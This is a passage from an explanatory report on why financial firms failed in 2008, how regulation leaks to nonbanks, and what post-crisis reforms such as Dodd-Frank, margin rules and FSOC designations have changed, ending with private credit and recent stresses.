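| Lehman Brothers | In form | Bankruptcy |
| Merrill Lynch | In form | Bank of America bought it |
| AIG | In form | The government committed up to $182.3 billion |
| Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | In form | They became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve |
| New Century | None | Bankruptcy |
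| Reserve Primary Fund | None | Its shares fell below $1 after a run |

Seven of the fifteen firms were fully supervised, six were supervised only in form and two were not supervised. The SEC did regulate the Reserve Primary Fund's investments and disclosure, but the fund had no capital requirement. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the hardest to classify. They had their own supervisor, but Congress had set their minimum capital very low, and the Inquiry Commission put their combined assets and guarantees at 75 times their capital. Counting them as supervised only in form would change the totals to five fully supervised, eight supervised in form and two unsupervised.

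Supervised firms also rank highest when failures are measured by rescue money instead of by the number of firms. Hennessey and colleagues judged in their dissent that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were by far the most expensive failures for taxpayers. But rescue costs are a poor measure of damage, because Lehman received no rescue and its bankruptcy helped set off the panic.

The tally does not support the simplest version of the perimeter explanation, in which firms outside the perimeter fail and supervised firms stay safe. But the tally leaves out the firms that survived. Thousands of fully supervised banks survived the crisis, while none of the five big investment banks was still an independent investment bank by the end of September 2008. All the buyers in the table, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, were fully supervised banking groups.

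Better supervision may not be the reason. Banks inside the perimeter also had insured deposits and could borrow from the Federal Reserve, so their creditors had less reason to withdraw their money. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sought bank status during the panic partly for this protection. The tally also can't show where the risk began, because supervised banks bore much of the loss on loans that lightly supervised lenders had made.

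### The rival accounts

The Inquiry Commission's majority, six of its ten members, accepts both explanations. It describes gaps in the oversight of shadow banking and derivatives but also says that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." On AIG, it blames both the deregulation of swaps and OTS's failure to use its authority effectively. The tally fits this combined explanation fairly well. The majority is less convincing when it calls the crisis avoidable, because it says little about why supervisors in other countries failed too.

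Hennessey and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to what the firms had in common: concentrated bets on housing, too little capital and too much short-term debt. They agree that supervision of the investment banks was weak, but they rank it low as a cause because commercial banks and European banks failed as well. Their account explains better than any other why so many kinds of firm failed. It does not explain why all five investment banks lost their independence while many commercial banks with mortgage losses did not. Prudential supervision is also supposed to control capital and short-term debt, so these weaknesses were partly a failure of supervision.

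The fourth dissenter, Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, blames government housing policy. He argues that it produced 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages. He points out that banks and savings banks failed even though Congress had tightened their supervision in 1991. The Center for American Progress notes that his main argument depends on the count of 27 million. That count comes from one researcher, Edward Pinto, who included many kinds of loans besides subprime ones.

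Wallison also says that other countries had small housing losses when their bubbles burst, which is hard to reconcile with the failed Irish and Spanish lenders his fellow dissenters cite. He calls AIG an outlier because it was the only company known to have failed over credit default swaps. But specialist bond insurers had made similar promises and got into similar trouble, so AIG was unusual mainly for its size.

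The economist Ross Levine made the strongest case that supervision failed in *An Autopsy of the US Financial System* (2010). He argued that senior officials learned over the years that their policies were encouraging dangerous risks and kept those policies anyway. Washington Mutual and Bear Stearns fit this account well, since supervisory staff had identified the problems at both. AIG fits less well because its supervisor missed the danger until late. Timothy Geithner, by then Treasury secretary, said in January 2010 that "no one was adequately aware of what was really going on at AIG."

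Peirce counts more than 400 regulators that supervised some part of AIG. She believes the threat of failure would have disciplined the company better than another regulator could. The count does show that adding regulators does not solve the problem, although most of the 400 had no responsibility for AIGFP. But creditors and customers did not restrain the investment banks or AIG while the risk was building up. They lent to Bear Stearns overnight and accepted AIG's credit rating in place of cash. Some may have expected a rescue, but the government first helped a big investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March 2008, after the dangerous positions were in place.

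Charles Goodhart and others add that strict rules for banks drive business outside the perimeter. If so, the two explanations overlap, because supervisors who tighten the rules inside the perimeter also enlarge the problem outside it.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Regulators' lack of authority by itself explains few of the large failures. In the tally, it explains those of New Century and the Reserve Primary Fund. It explains more about how the risk arose, because lightly supervised lenders made many of the loans and lightly regulated conduits funded them. Even so, the Federal Reserve had power over mortgage lending that it did not use, and bank supervisors had approved the capital rules that made conduits attractive.

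Supervisors' failure to use their authority explains the troubles of more of the large firms than gaps in the perimeter do. Seven of the fifteen had supervisors with clear powers. Washington Mutual and IndyMac are clear cases of supervisors not using them. At Citigroup and Wachovia, examiners seem to have shared the bankers' view that highly rated securities and rising house prices made the risk small, and more authority would not have corrected that mistake. The fall in house prices affected all the firms, which explains why so many got into trouble at once, but those with more capital could survive losses that would bankrupt others.

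Neither explanation fits the six nominally supervised firms well. OTS did not understand AIG's swaps, so clearer powers over AIGFP would have helped it little before 2008. The SEC's staff knew about Bear Stearns's borrowing, but the agency lacked firm powers because its program was voluntary, and its standards were too weak. Both agencies had far too few people for the size of the firms.

Supervision in name only can be worse than no supervision, because it gives other regulators a reason to stop looking. European regulators largely left AIGFP's London office to OTS once they had accepted OTS as an equivalent supervisor. They relied on its formal status, but OTS's own director did not know how much AIGFP might owe.

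## When financial rules tighten, how much activity moves outside them?

Strict rules raise a bank's costs but not those of competitors outside the rules. Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that any effective rule therefore pushes business to firms just outside it. His own proposal with Avinash Persaud, for capital requirements that change over time, had the same weakness. If such requirements are highest in a boom, they push business out just when other lenders are most eager to take it. Goodhart expected firms to complain of unfair competition and higher borrowing costs wherever regulators drew the line, and thought the complaints would be partly justified.

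*Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) adds a second border that financial activity can cross, the one between countries. A company that cannot get a loan from a strictly regulated bank may turn to a lightly regulated fund at home or to a bank with a foreign supervisor.

### When a leaky rule still helps

Leakage is the share of an activity cut back by a rule that reappears among firms the rule does not cover. Suppose a rule cuts lending inside the perimeter by an amount C. A share L of that lending reappears outside, where each dollar carries R times as much risk as it did inside. If we count the risk of one dollar of inside lending as 1, then:

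Change in total risk = −C + (C × L × R) = −C × (1 − L × R)

Total risk falls as long as L × R is less than 1. The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| Cut inside (C) | Leakage (L) | Relative risk outside (R) | Risk added outside | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30% | 1.5 | 45 | −55 |
| $100 | 30% | 4 | 120 | +20 |
| $100 | 80% | 1.5 | 120 | +20 |
| $100 | 80% | 0.5 | 40 | −60 |

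With 30% leakage, the rule backfires only if the firms outside it are more than 3.3 times as risky as the firms inside. With 80% leakage, that threshold falls to 1.25 times. A rule with heavy leakage can still work well if the business moves to safer firms, as in the last row.

The formula leaves out the lending that stays inside the rules, which may become safer. If banks keep $900 of loans and their extra capital reduces the risk on those loans by 5%, risk falls by 45, which turns the +20 in the table into −25. R is also hard to measure, because it depends on who bears the losses. Before 2008, conduits appeared to be outside the banks, but the banks that had guaranteed them took nearly all their losses.

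### British banks and foreign branches

The most direct estimate of leakage comes from Britain, where the Financial Services Authority (FSA) used to set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets. These minimums applied to British banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches. Branches are legally part of the parent company, and they followed their home country's rule, typically 8%.

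Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek's *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014) used confidential data from 1998 to 2007 on 104 banks subject to capital requirements set by the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) and 173 foreign branches that were not. The FSA based its decisions mainly on a bank's organization, systems and reporting, and paid little attention to its loan growth, so changes in the requirements were fairly close to an experiment. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, growth in its lending to nonfinancial businesses fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks generally met the higher requirement by holding back on loans instead of raising new capital.

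The researchers then compared each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When higher requirements reduced those banks' lending growth by one point, the branch's lending grew by about three points more. But the average branch lent only £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. Adjusting for the size and number of lenders gives the leakage:

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

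Branches therefore replaced about a third of the lost lending. By the formula, the branches would have cancelled the benefit only if they were about three times as risky as the regulated banks. That seems unlikely, because their parent banks had their own supervisors and a minimum ratio of 8%, compared with an average of nearly 11% for the regulated banks.

Total leakage was probably higher than a third, because companies could also borrow from abroad or sell bonds. The study leaves out loans to households, most of which were mortgages that banks often moved off their books. It measures the effect of changing one bank's requirement. If every bank's requirement rose at once, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, so each might cut its lending by less.

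Aiyar and colleagues found early evidence that leakage was greater within groups that owned both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. These groups could move loans between the two sets of books and keep the customer.

### Who bought the banks' corporate loans

The British branches were still banks, but in the United States much of the lending that banks gave up went to investment funds and other firms without insured deposits. Irani, Iyer and colleagues traced this shift in *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), using a confidential federal register of large corporate loans from 1993 to 2014. Several lenders share each of these loans and can sell their shares later.

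A bank might sell its share of a loan because its capital is low or because the borrower is in trouble. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. Banks whose capital had weakened were more likely to sell, especially if the loan was already in default and so required more capital. Nonbanks' share of a loan averaged about 23%, and a typical (one standard deviation) fall in the capital of the loan's banks was associated with a rise of 3.25 percentage points in that share.

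Most of this evidence concerns banks that were short of capital, whatever the reason. A further test used unexpected details in the American version of Basel III, the international capital agreement that followed the crisis. These details left some banks with less capital than they had planned, for reasons unrelated to their corporate loans. Those banks also sold loans, and nonbanks again bought them.

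The study does not report what share of banks' lost lending reappeared elsewhere, so it gives no value for L. It provides more evidence on R. During the 2008 crisis, loans with more nonbank money were less likely to be renewed, and the affected companies did not make up the difference with other loans of this kind. Prices also fell further for loans with more nonbank money. A typical difference in the nonbank share before the crisis accounted for about a fifth of the average price fall in 2008.

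The effects were strongest where the nonbanks were securities dealers or hedge funds, whose own lenders or investors could withdraw their money quickly. Nonbanks with steadier funding could buy loans when others had to sell. The relative risk of nonbanks therefore depends on their funding as well as their loans. Irani and colleagues do not conclude that nonbank lending was harmful overall, because it may have given companies cheaper credit in normal years.

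### The guidance on leveraged loans

In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. Banks changed little until November 2014, when the agencies clarified what they expected by publishing answers to frequently asked questions.

Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and that nonbanks took over part of the business. They saw no sign that nonbanks lent on easier terms than banks. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans. The researchers called this a "revolving door of risk" and doubted that the guidance had made the financial system safer, although it reduced banks' own leveraged lending.

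On December 5, 2025, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance. In a joint release (OCC, 2025), they called it "overly restrictive" and said it had pushed this lending outside the regulatory perimeter. They also said that it had covered some loans by mistake, and that they had never sent it to Congress, although GAO had found that the law required them to. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its own version when Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) appeared that month.

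The banks' loss of market share shows that some lending moved outside the guidance, but not that the guidance increased total risk. If nonbanks lent on similar terms, R might have been close to 1, and the guidance would have reduced risk even if a substantial share of the lending moved. The better argument against the guidance is that banks still financed some of the loans indirectly. The OCC's release notes that banks buy securities backed by leveraged loans and lend to the funds that make such loans.

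### Regulation or technology?

Nonbanks can also grow because they offer something banks do not. Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru tried to separate this cause from tighter regulation in the American mortgage market, where the nonbank share of new loans roughly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Some of the growth came from online lenders.

"Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks" examines four changes that tightened regulation or its enforcement for banks. They include higher capital requirements, a wave of mortgage lawsuits, and the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's former supervisor, which put the savings banks it had overseen under the OCC. The changes affected some places more than others because some had more of the affected lenders. Banks cut lending most in the hardest-hit places, and nonbanks filled part of the gap. The result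 for the savings banks shows that business can move when supervision gets stricter, even if the rules still cover the same kinds of firms.

The researchers used a model of the market to attribute about 60% of nonbanks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. They also measure something different from the British study, because the 60% is a share of nonbanks' growth and not of banks' lost lending. Still, the estimate for technology suggests that not all growth outside banks is leakage. Online lenders charged slightly more than other lenders, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience.

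In a 2019 lecture, Seru (2019) argued that anyone assessing a rule should analyze its effects on banks and shadow banks side by side.

### Private credit and the banks behind it

Private credit consists mostly of loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees its growth to more than a trillion dollars as a sign that rules have overburdened banks, according to Banking Dive. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chairman, has pointed out that some private credit firms have a lot of debt and close ties to banks.

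Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein studied business development companies, a type of fund that lends to medium-sized firms. They connected the growth of these funds to bank capital rules, but found that the typical fund had several times the capital a bank would need. By the measures used for banks, its capital was about 36% of its risk-weighted assets.

The funds get much of their borrowed money from banks, and the capital rules make this lending attractive to banks. The table assumes a 10% capital requirement, with a risk weight of 100% for a loan to a company and 20% for a well-protected loan to a fund.

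| | Bank lends to the company | Fund lends, with half the money from a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to the company | $100 | $100 |
| The bank's own loan | $100 | $50 |
| Capital the bank needs | $10 | $1 |
| Loss the fund's investors absorb first | None | $50 |
| Loss needed to use up the bank's capital | $10 | $51 |

The company's loan is much less dangerous to the bank in the second column, so R is well below 1. But the same $10 of capital that supports one direct loan could support bank lending to ten of these funds, which together could lend companies $1,000. Total risk might rise even though each loan has a bigger cushion. American law limits how much business development companies can borrow, so the result for them may not hold for other private funds.

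Viral Acharya, Nicola Cetorelli and Bruce Tuckman argue that regulation has changed the form of the risk but left it tied to banks, rather than moving it to other firms. A bank that used to lend to a company now lends to a fund that lends to the company. It may also promise the fund a credit line, which the fund is most likely to use when markets are in trouble and the bank's other customers want cash too. Their evidence includes national financial accounts, which show that nonbanks rely heavily on banks for funding, and share prices, which show that the two groups' fortunes are linked.

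These findings can both be right. Chernenko and colleagues show that a fund's investors would absorb large losses before its bank did, which makes defaults less worrying. But a fund with plenty of capital can still run short of cash and draw on its credit line at the worst moment. In September 2026, Volkova's *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* reported that proposed cuts to the minimum risk weights for certain securitizations and corporate loans could encourage banks to finance or hold more private credit.

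### Should rules be looser because they leak?

Guillaume Plantin gave a formal argument for looser rules. In his model, banks borrow too much because some of the losses from their failure fall on people who use bank debt as money. A capital requirement corrects this, but banks can avoid it through a shadow market hidden from the regulator. The stricter the requirement, the more they gain by avoiding it. Beyond some point, tightening it increases the total risk to people who hold the debt of banks and shadow banks. It may then be better to relax the requirement until banks stop using the shadow market.

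Juliane Begenau and Tim Landvoigt built a model that also predicts more shadow banking when bank rules tighten, but they reached the opposite conclusion. Savers value safe, money-like debt, so when banks must use less debt, savers accept lower interest on what remains, including the debt of shadow banks. Shadow banks can then borrow more cheaply, so they grow and take on more debt.

But a higher capital requirement also reduces the benefit banks get from deposit insurance, which lets them borrow cheaply even if they take large risks. Shadow banks then compete with less subsidized rivals, so they have less reason to take risks themselves. In the model, shadow banking grows, but the system as a whole becomes safer. Using American data, the best capital requirement is around 16%, though that number depends heavily on how the model represents shadow banks and is not a precise target.

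The two models reach different conclusions largely because they represent shadow banking differently. In Plantin's model, the shadow market is a way for banks themselves to avoid the rule, much like the conduits of 2007. Begenau and Landvoigt's shadow banks are separate firms that compete with banks and can fail on their own. Today's private credit funds have features of both, since they have their own investors but borrow from banks. Plantin's argument becomes stronger as more of the funds' risk returns to banks through loans and credit lines.

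Rules also change because of pressure from the firms they cover. Di Lucido and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in American banking, in which outsiders offer bank-like services without most of the rules, and banks respond by asking the government to regulate their competitors or relax their own restrictions. Banks often argue that the restrictions push business beyond regulators' reach, which is also the reason the OCC and the FDIC gave in 2025. When lawmakers have extended regulation to more of the financial system, they have mostly done so after a scandal or a crisis.

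### Rules for firms and rules for activities

Entity-based regulation applies to a firm because of its type. A bank has to hold capital and admit examiners whatever it does with its money. Activity-based regulation applies to anyone who does a certain thing. A minimum down payment on all mortgages, for example, would apply equally to a bank, a mortgage company and an online lender.

An activity-based rule should leak less, because a borrower cannot avoid it by switching to a different kind of lender. In the formula, it mainly reduces L. But firms can still redesign the activity so it falls outside the rule's definition, much as AIG's swaps stayed outside insurance law.

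Rules that apply to an activity also need someone to enforce them. The Federal Reserve had power over all mortgage lenders, but this did little to restrain the independent ones, which it did not examine.

Activity-based rules are also weaker against runs. A firm's loans might all meet every standard while the firm funds them with money it has to repay tomorrow. Only a supervisor who looks at the whole firm can see that mismatch or require more capital and cash. Entity-based rules are therefore still necessary for firms whose failure could spread. One way to apply them to a firm without a bank charter is designation, in which a public body brings the firm under stricter supervision.

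Limiting leakage across national borders requires supervisors to cooperate. Basel III includes an extra capital requirement that a country can raise during a lending boom, and other countries' supervisors are supposed to apply it to their own banks' loans there. Under this rule, the foreign branches in the British study would have lost much of their advantage. Aiyar and colleagues see their results as a good reason for this kind of agreement, but the agreement covers only banks, so a fund could still take over the lending.

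Regulators can also influence firms outside the rules through the banks that lend to them. If the risk weight on the bank's loan to the fund in the private credit table rose from 20% to 50%, the bank would need $2.50 of capital instead of $1. The fund would probably pay more to borrow, and no one would have to supervise it directly. This works only as long as the fund depends on banks, and the higher capital requirement gives it a reason to borrow from insurers or other investors instead.

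## What did the reforms after 2008 change, and where has the risk gone since?

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulated both activities and firms. It set conditions on swaps and home loans regardless of who sold them, and it created a council that could place individual nonbank firms under Federal Reserve supervision. Most of the rules on activities are still in force. The council has designated four firms for supervision, and all four designations had ended by October 2018.

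### What the law would have caught at AIG

Dodd-Frank requires central clearing of standard swaps. The buyer and seller each contract with a clearinghouse instead of with each other, and the clearinghouse collects collateral from both. Regulators have applied the requirement to common interest rate swaps and to swaps on broad indexes of corporate debt. AIG's swaps on CDO layers were custom contracts that no clearinghouse would have accepted.

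Swaps outside a clearinghouse fall under margin rules, which would have mattered much more to AIG. Large financial firms must now hand over the full change in a swap's market value, usually every day. The thresholds of 4% or 8% in AIG's contracts would break that rule. The parties must also set aside initial margin when they sign, with an exemption of up to $50 million. On the standard schedule, a credit swap lasting more than five years requires initial margin of 10% of its face value. For AIG's $78 billion of multi-sector swaps, that is about $7.8 billion, more than eight times what AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) earned in 2006. Firms may instead use an approved model, which can give a lower figure.

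AIG would probably have sold far fewer swaps at that price. If it had sold them anyway, it would have faced collateral calls earlier under the new rules and could still have run out of cash, because margin protects a seller's customers more than it protects the seller.

Dealers must also register and must report their trades to central databases, much as GAO had wanted in 1994. The SEC oversees swaps on single securities, which would include AIG's CDO swaps. Dealers in those swaps began to register with the SEC only in late 2021.

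| Reform | AIG's swaps | AIG's bond lending |
|---|---|---|
| Central clearing | Missed: custom contracts | Missed |
| Margin on other swaps | Caught | Missed |
| Dealer registration and trade reports | Caught | Missed |
| Federal Reserve supervision of savings banks' parents | Within reach | Within reach, though states still supervise the insurers |
| Designation | Within reach, if the council had acted in time | The same |

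None of the new rules on specific activities addressed the danger of funding mortgage securities with one-month loans, as AIG's bond lending did. Dodd-Frank did require the SEC to make securities lending more transparent, though. The SEC adopted a reporting rule in 2023, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court sent it back for more analysis of its economic effects. The rule covers the terms of each loan but would not reveal how the lender invests the cash it receives. Only a supervisor looking at the whole group would have been likely to connect the bond lending with the swaps.

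The Office of Thrift Supervision closed in 2011, and the Federal Reserve took over supervision of the parent companies of savings banks. A group like AIG would now have a much stronger supervisor, but a company can leave that supervision by giving up its bank. The Federal Reserve supervised the insurer MetLife because it owned an ordinary bank. MetLife sold that bank's deposits to GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, and left federal supervision in early 2013.

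Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose examiners can inspect any mortgage lender or broker. This closed the gap that Edward Gramlich had complained about. Since January 2014, lenders have also had to make a reasonable, documented judgment that a borrower can repay, which rules out most of the low-documentation lending of 2006. The bureau protects borrowers but does not set capital requirements for lenders, and its coverage depends on how many examiners it sends out. In April 2025 its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, wrote that the bureau would halve its examinations and shift its attention back toward banks.

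### Four designations

The Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members include the heads of the federal financial regulators. The council can designate a nonbank for supervision by the Federal Reserve, which then sets prudential standards for the company. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's. The legal test is whether the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its business, "could pose a threat" to American financial stability (Federal Register, 2026).

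| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after AIG had shrunk by about half since 2007 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it had sold most of its business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital is the strongest example in favor of designation. It had relied heavily on short-term debt, and in 2015 General Electric decided to sell most of it, partly to escape the extra supervision. That left the financial system with one fewer large firm vulnerable to runs, and the council lifted the designation. Designation achieved much less at the insurers, because the Federal Reserve had not completed capital standards for them before their designations ended.

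MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for it on three grounds. The council had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress, though it had committed to making such assessments in its 2012 guidance. It had assumed that MetLife's failure would spread losses but had not properly estimated their size. It had also ignored what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but under President Trump it dropped the case in January 2018.

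On the first point, the council answered that the legal test is how a company's distress would affect others, however unlikely that distress may be. That is a natural reading of the statute, and AIG's failure had seemed very unlikely until 2007. Judge Collyer's stronger argument was that the council had to follow its own guidance. An agency that wants to drop a published test can do so openly, as the council did in 2023.

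### Guidance that changes with the administration

The council rewrote its 2012 guidance in 2019 under President Trump and again in 2023 under President Biden. On March 25, 2026, it voted unanimously to propose a fourth version. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the proposal as generally a return to the 2019 version.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Address risky activities | No fixed order | Address risky activities |
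| Cost-benefit analysis before designation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimate of how likely the company is to get into trouble | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a "threat" | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of finance's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

The proposal also adds a step in which the council would identify what a company or its regulators could do to avoid designation, and give them time to do it. It newly treats regulation as a possible danger, because undue burdens could slow growth and weaken the financial system. In the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the council should look at practices across markets before singling out firms.

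That order makes sense for a risk many firms share, since designating one of them would only push the business to the others. It would have worked less well for AIG's bond lending, because the danger came from how one company funded itself. The council also cannot write rules for most activities. Under the proposal, it could notify the responsible agency and ask for its plans in writing.

The cost-benefit test has a deeper problem with rare disasters, because its result depends on a probability that is hard to estimate. Take an invented example in which a company's failure would do $500 billion of damage, and supervision would prevent all of it for $200 million a year. Companies rated AA, as AIG was in 2006, have historically defaulted at a rate of around 1 in 5,000 a year. At that rate, the expected benefit of supervision is $100 million a year, and the council would leave the company alone.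 If the true chance of failure is 1 in 100, the benefit is $5 billion. The test would therefore have depended on the credit rating that misled AIG's customers. An analyst could get a better answer by asking how the firm would fare in a housing slump, but the proposal would still require guessing a probability.

The proposal is not final, as far as the council's public record shows. The comment period closed on May 14, 2026. In July the council was still working "toward finalizing the guidance," according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) reports that on September 29 the council voted only on its budget and the minutes of its last meeting.

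Looser guidance in 2023 did not lead to any designations either. CIGFO, a group of inspectors general, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council said the committee had not met because the council had selected no company for designation. Other committees kept watching for risks, so the inspectors found no failure to carry out the law. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

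### How much finance is outside banks now

Nonbanks held about $257 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, according to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. Much of this belongs to pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds that borrow little. The board's narrower measure, which covers nonbanks with bank-like risks, is less than a third of the $257 trillion.

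Nonbanks made about two thirds of new American home loans in 2022, up from 39% in 2008, according to a report the council published in 2024. Their share of mortgage servicing, which means collecting the payments and passing them on to investors, rose from 4% to 54% by value. A servicer often has to pay investors on time even when homeowners miss payments, and nonbank servicers rely on bank credit lines to cover the difference. The loans are safer than in 2006, but the companies that make and service them could still run short of cash in a slump.

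Private credit has grown fast from a much smaller base. The IMF put it at about $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2023, including money that investors had promised but funds had not yet lent. Banks supply part of it. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said in March 2026 that large banks' lending commitments to nonbank financial firms had grown by about 9% a year over the past decade, roughly three times as fast as their lending to ordinary businesses (Cook (2026), in *Reflections on financial stability*).

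### Life insurers and Bermuda

Life insurers are among the biggest buyers of private credit. By common industry estimates, it makes up about a third of American life insurers' investments, although those estimates include bonds that large, sound companies sell privately. Several private credit managers now own life insurers or manage insurers' money, which gives the managers a steady supply of cash from people saving for retirement.

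Many of these insurers also pass some of their obligations to reinsurers in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, often companies in the same group. The rating agency Moody's estimated that they had moved nearly $800 billion of reserves offshore by 2023. One attraction of Bermuda is that an insurer there can, within limits, discount future payments at the return it expects on its own investments. Riskier investments with higher expected returns can therefore make the same obligations look smaller.

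| Promise to pay $100 in ten years | Reserve needed today |
|---|---|
| Discounted at 4% a year | $67.56 |
| Discounted at 6% a year | $55.84 |

In this invented example, moving the promise from the first rule to the second frees $11.72, although the customer is still owed $100. That looks like regulatory arbitrage if the 6% return comes with a matching risk of default. Defenders of offshore reinsurance answer that American reserve rules are more cautious than they need to be, and that the European Union and the American state commissioners recognize Bermuda's supervision as sound. The commissioners have still become uneasy, and in 2025 they adopted a guideline that requires insurers to test whether the assets behind large reinsurance deals would be enough to pay customers.

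These arrangements resemble Banque AIG in one respect. The American insurer's accounts show a claim on a regulated reinsurer, but its commissioner may know little about the investments behind that claim. But annuity customers usually face a penalty for withdrawing money early, so they are much slower to leave than AIG's bond borrowers were.

### Tests since 2020

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about $100 billion in two weeks from money market funds that served institutions and bought private short-term debt. That was about 30% of those funds' assets. A reform intended to prevent runs may have made this one worse. The reform, which took effect in 2016, allowed such funds to charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, so investors watched that figure and left before it fell that far. In 2023 the SEC ended the link between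 that threshold and the fees and suspensions. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy Treasury bonds also sold them heavily in March 2020. The Federal Reserve revived several of its 2008 programs and bought about $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks.

A year later banks lost more than $10 billion on Archegos, a firm that invested Bill Hwang's fortune. Archegos used swaps in which banks paid it the gains on certain shares and it paid them the losses. The banks held the shares, so other investors could not see Archegos's positions, and each bank knew only its own part. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. An inquiry for Credit Suisse found that the bank had required collateral averaging 7.5% of the positions' value. Nobody supervised Archegos because Congress had told the SEC to exempt family investment firms from registering as advisers, but Credit Suisse could have asked for more collateral. As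 with AIG, supervised banks had taken large risks on a customer whose total exposure they did not know.

By September 2022, many British pension funds had borrowed against government bonds, known as gilts, to buy more of them. When the government announced large tax cuts that month without saying how it would pay for them, long-term interest rates jumped by more than a percentage point in a few days. A rise of one point can cut the price of a 30-year gilt by about a fifth. Suppose a fund had bought £100 of these gilts with £60 of borrowed money and £40 of its own. After such a fall, it would have £80 of gilts and still owe £60, leaving £20 of its own money. To get back to its earlier ratio of debt to its own money, it would have to find cash or sell £30 of gilts. Many funds tried to sell at once, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England stepped in and bought £19.3 billion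 of bonds.

The pension funds were solvent. Higher interest rates also reduce the present value of future pensions, so many funds were better off on paper. Their obligations stretched over decades, but they had to sell assets because they owed collateral immediately, as AIG had.

The largest American financial firms to fail since 2008 were banks that regulators examined regularly. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all failed in the spring of 2023, after runs by depositors whose balances were mostly above the insurance limit.

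Two bankruptcies in September 2025 drew attention back to private lending. Tricolor sold used cars on credit to people with weak credit records, and First Brands made car parts. Lenders alleged that each company had pledged the same assets as security for more than one loan. JPMorgan Chase wrote off $170 million on Tricolor. First Brands had borrowed mainly through widely traded loans and by selling customers' unpaid invoices, so it was not purely a case of private credit. The failures showed that both banks and nonbanks had checked collateral poorly, but neither bankruptcy set off a run.

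Cook used recent bankruptcies to draw a lesson about payment in kind, in which a struggling borrower adds interest to its debt instead of paying it. A loan that charges 10% a year this way grows from $100 to $121 in two years without a missed payment. She said in Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Cook Keeping Close Eye on Private Credit, Asset Valuations* (2025) that more such cases were likely where lenders' exposures were hard to see and a sector had grown quickly.

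In 2026, investors asked to withdraw money from private credit funds after a planned merger involving Blue Owl Capital, a large private credit manager, fell through. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called it a market correction in which some investors would lose money, and said he saw no connections to banks that might spread the trouble (American Bazaar). In June, members of a House committee questioned bank regulators about lending to private credit firms (Campbell, 2026, *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks*).

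### Is longer funding enough?

The main argument for private credit is that investors in a traditional fund cannot withdraw their money suddenly, because they agree to leave it in for seven years or more. The conduits of 2007, by contrast, had to keep renewing short-term debt. Cook said in November 2025 that the sector could make the financial system more stable because "it matches longer-maturity loans with longer-term funding." An American Banker article defending the industry quotes her and argues that investors who rushed to withdraw in 2026 had misunderstood what makes these funds strong.

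But many newer funds are sold to individuals and promise some access to cash. They commonly offer to buy back up to 5% of their shares each quarter. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1.2 billion, the fund can limit payments to $500 million, or about 42 cents for each dollar requested, and investors have to wait for the rest. The limit protects the fund from having to sell its loans quickly, but it also gives investors a reason to ask early, or to ask for more than they need, when they expect others to do the same. The result is closer to a slow run than to the panic of 2008, which gives the fund time to collect repayments on its loans.

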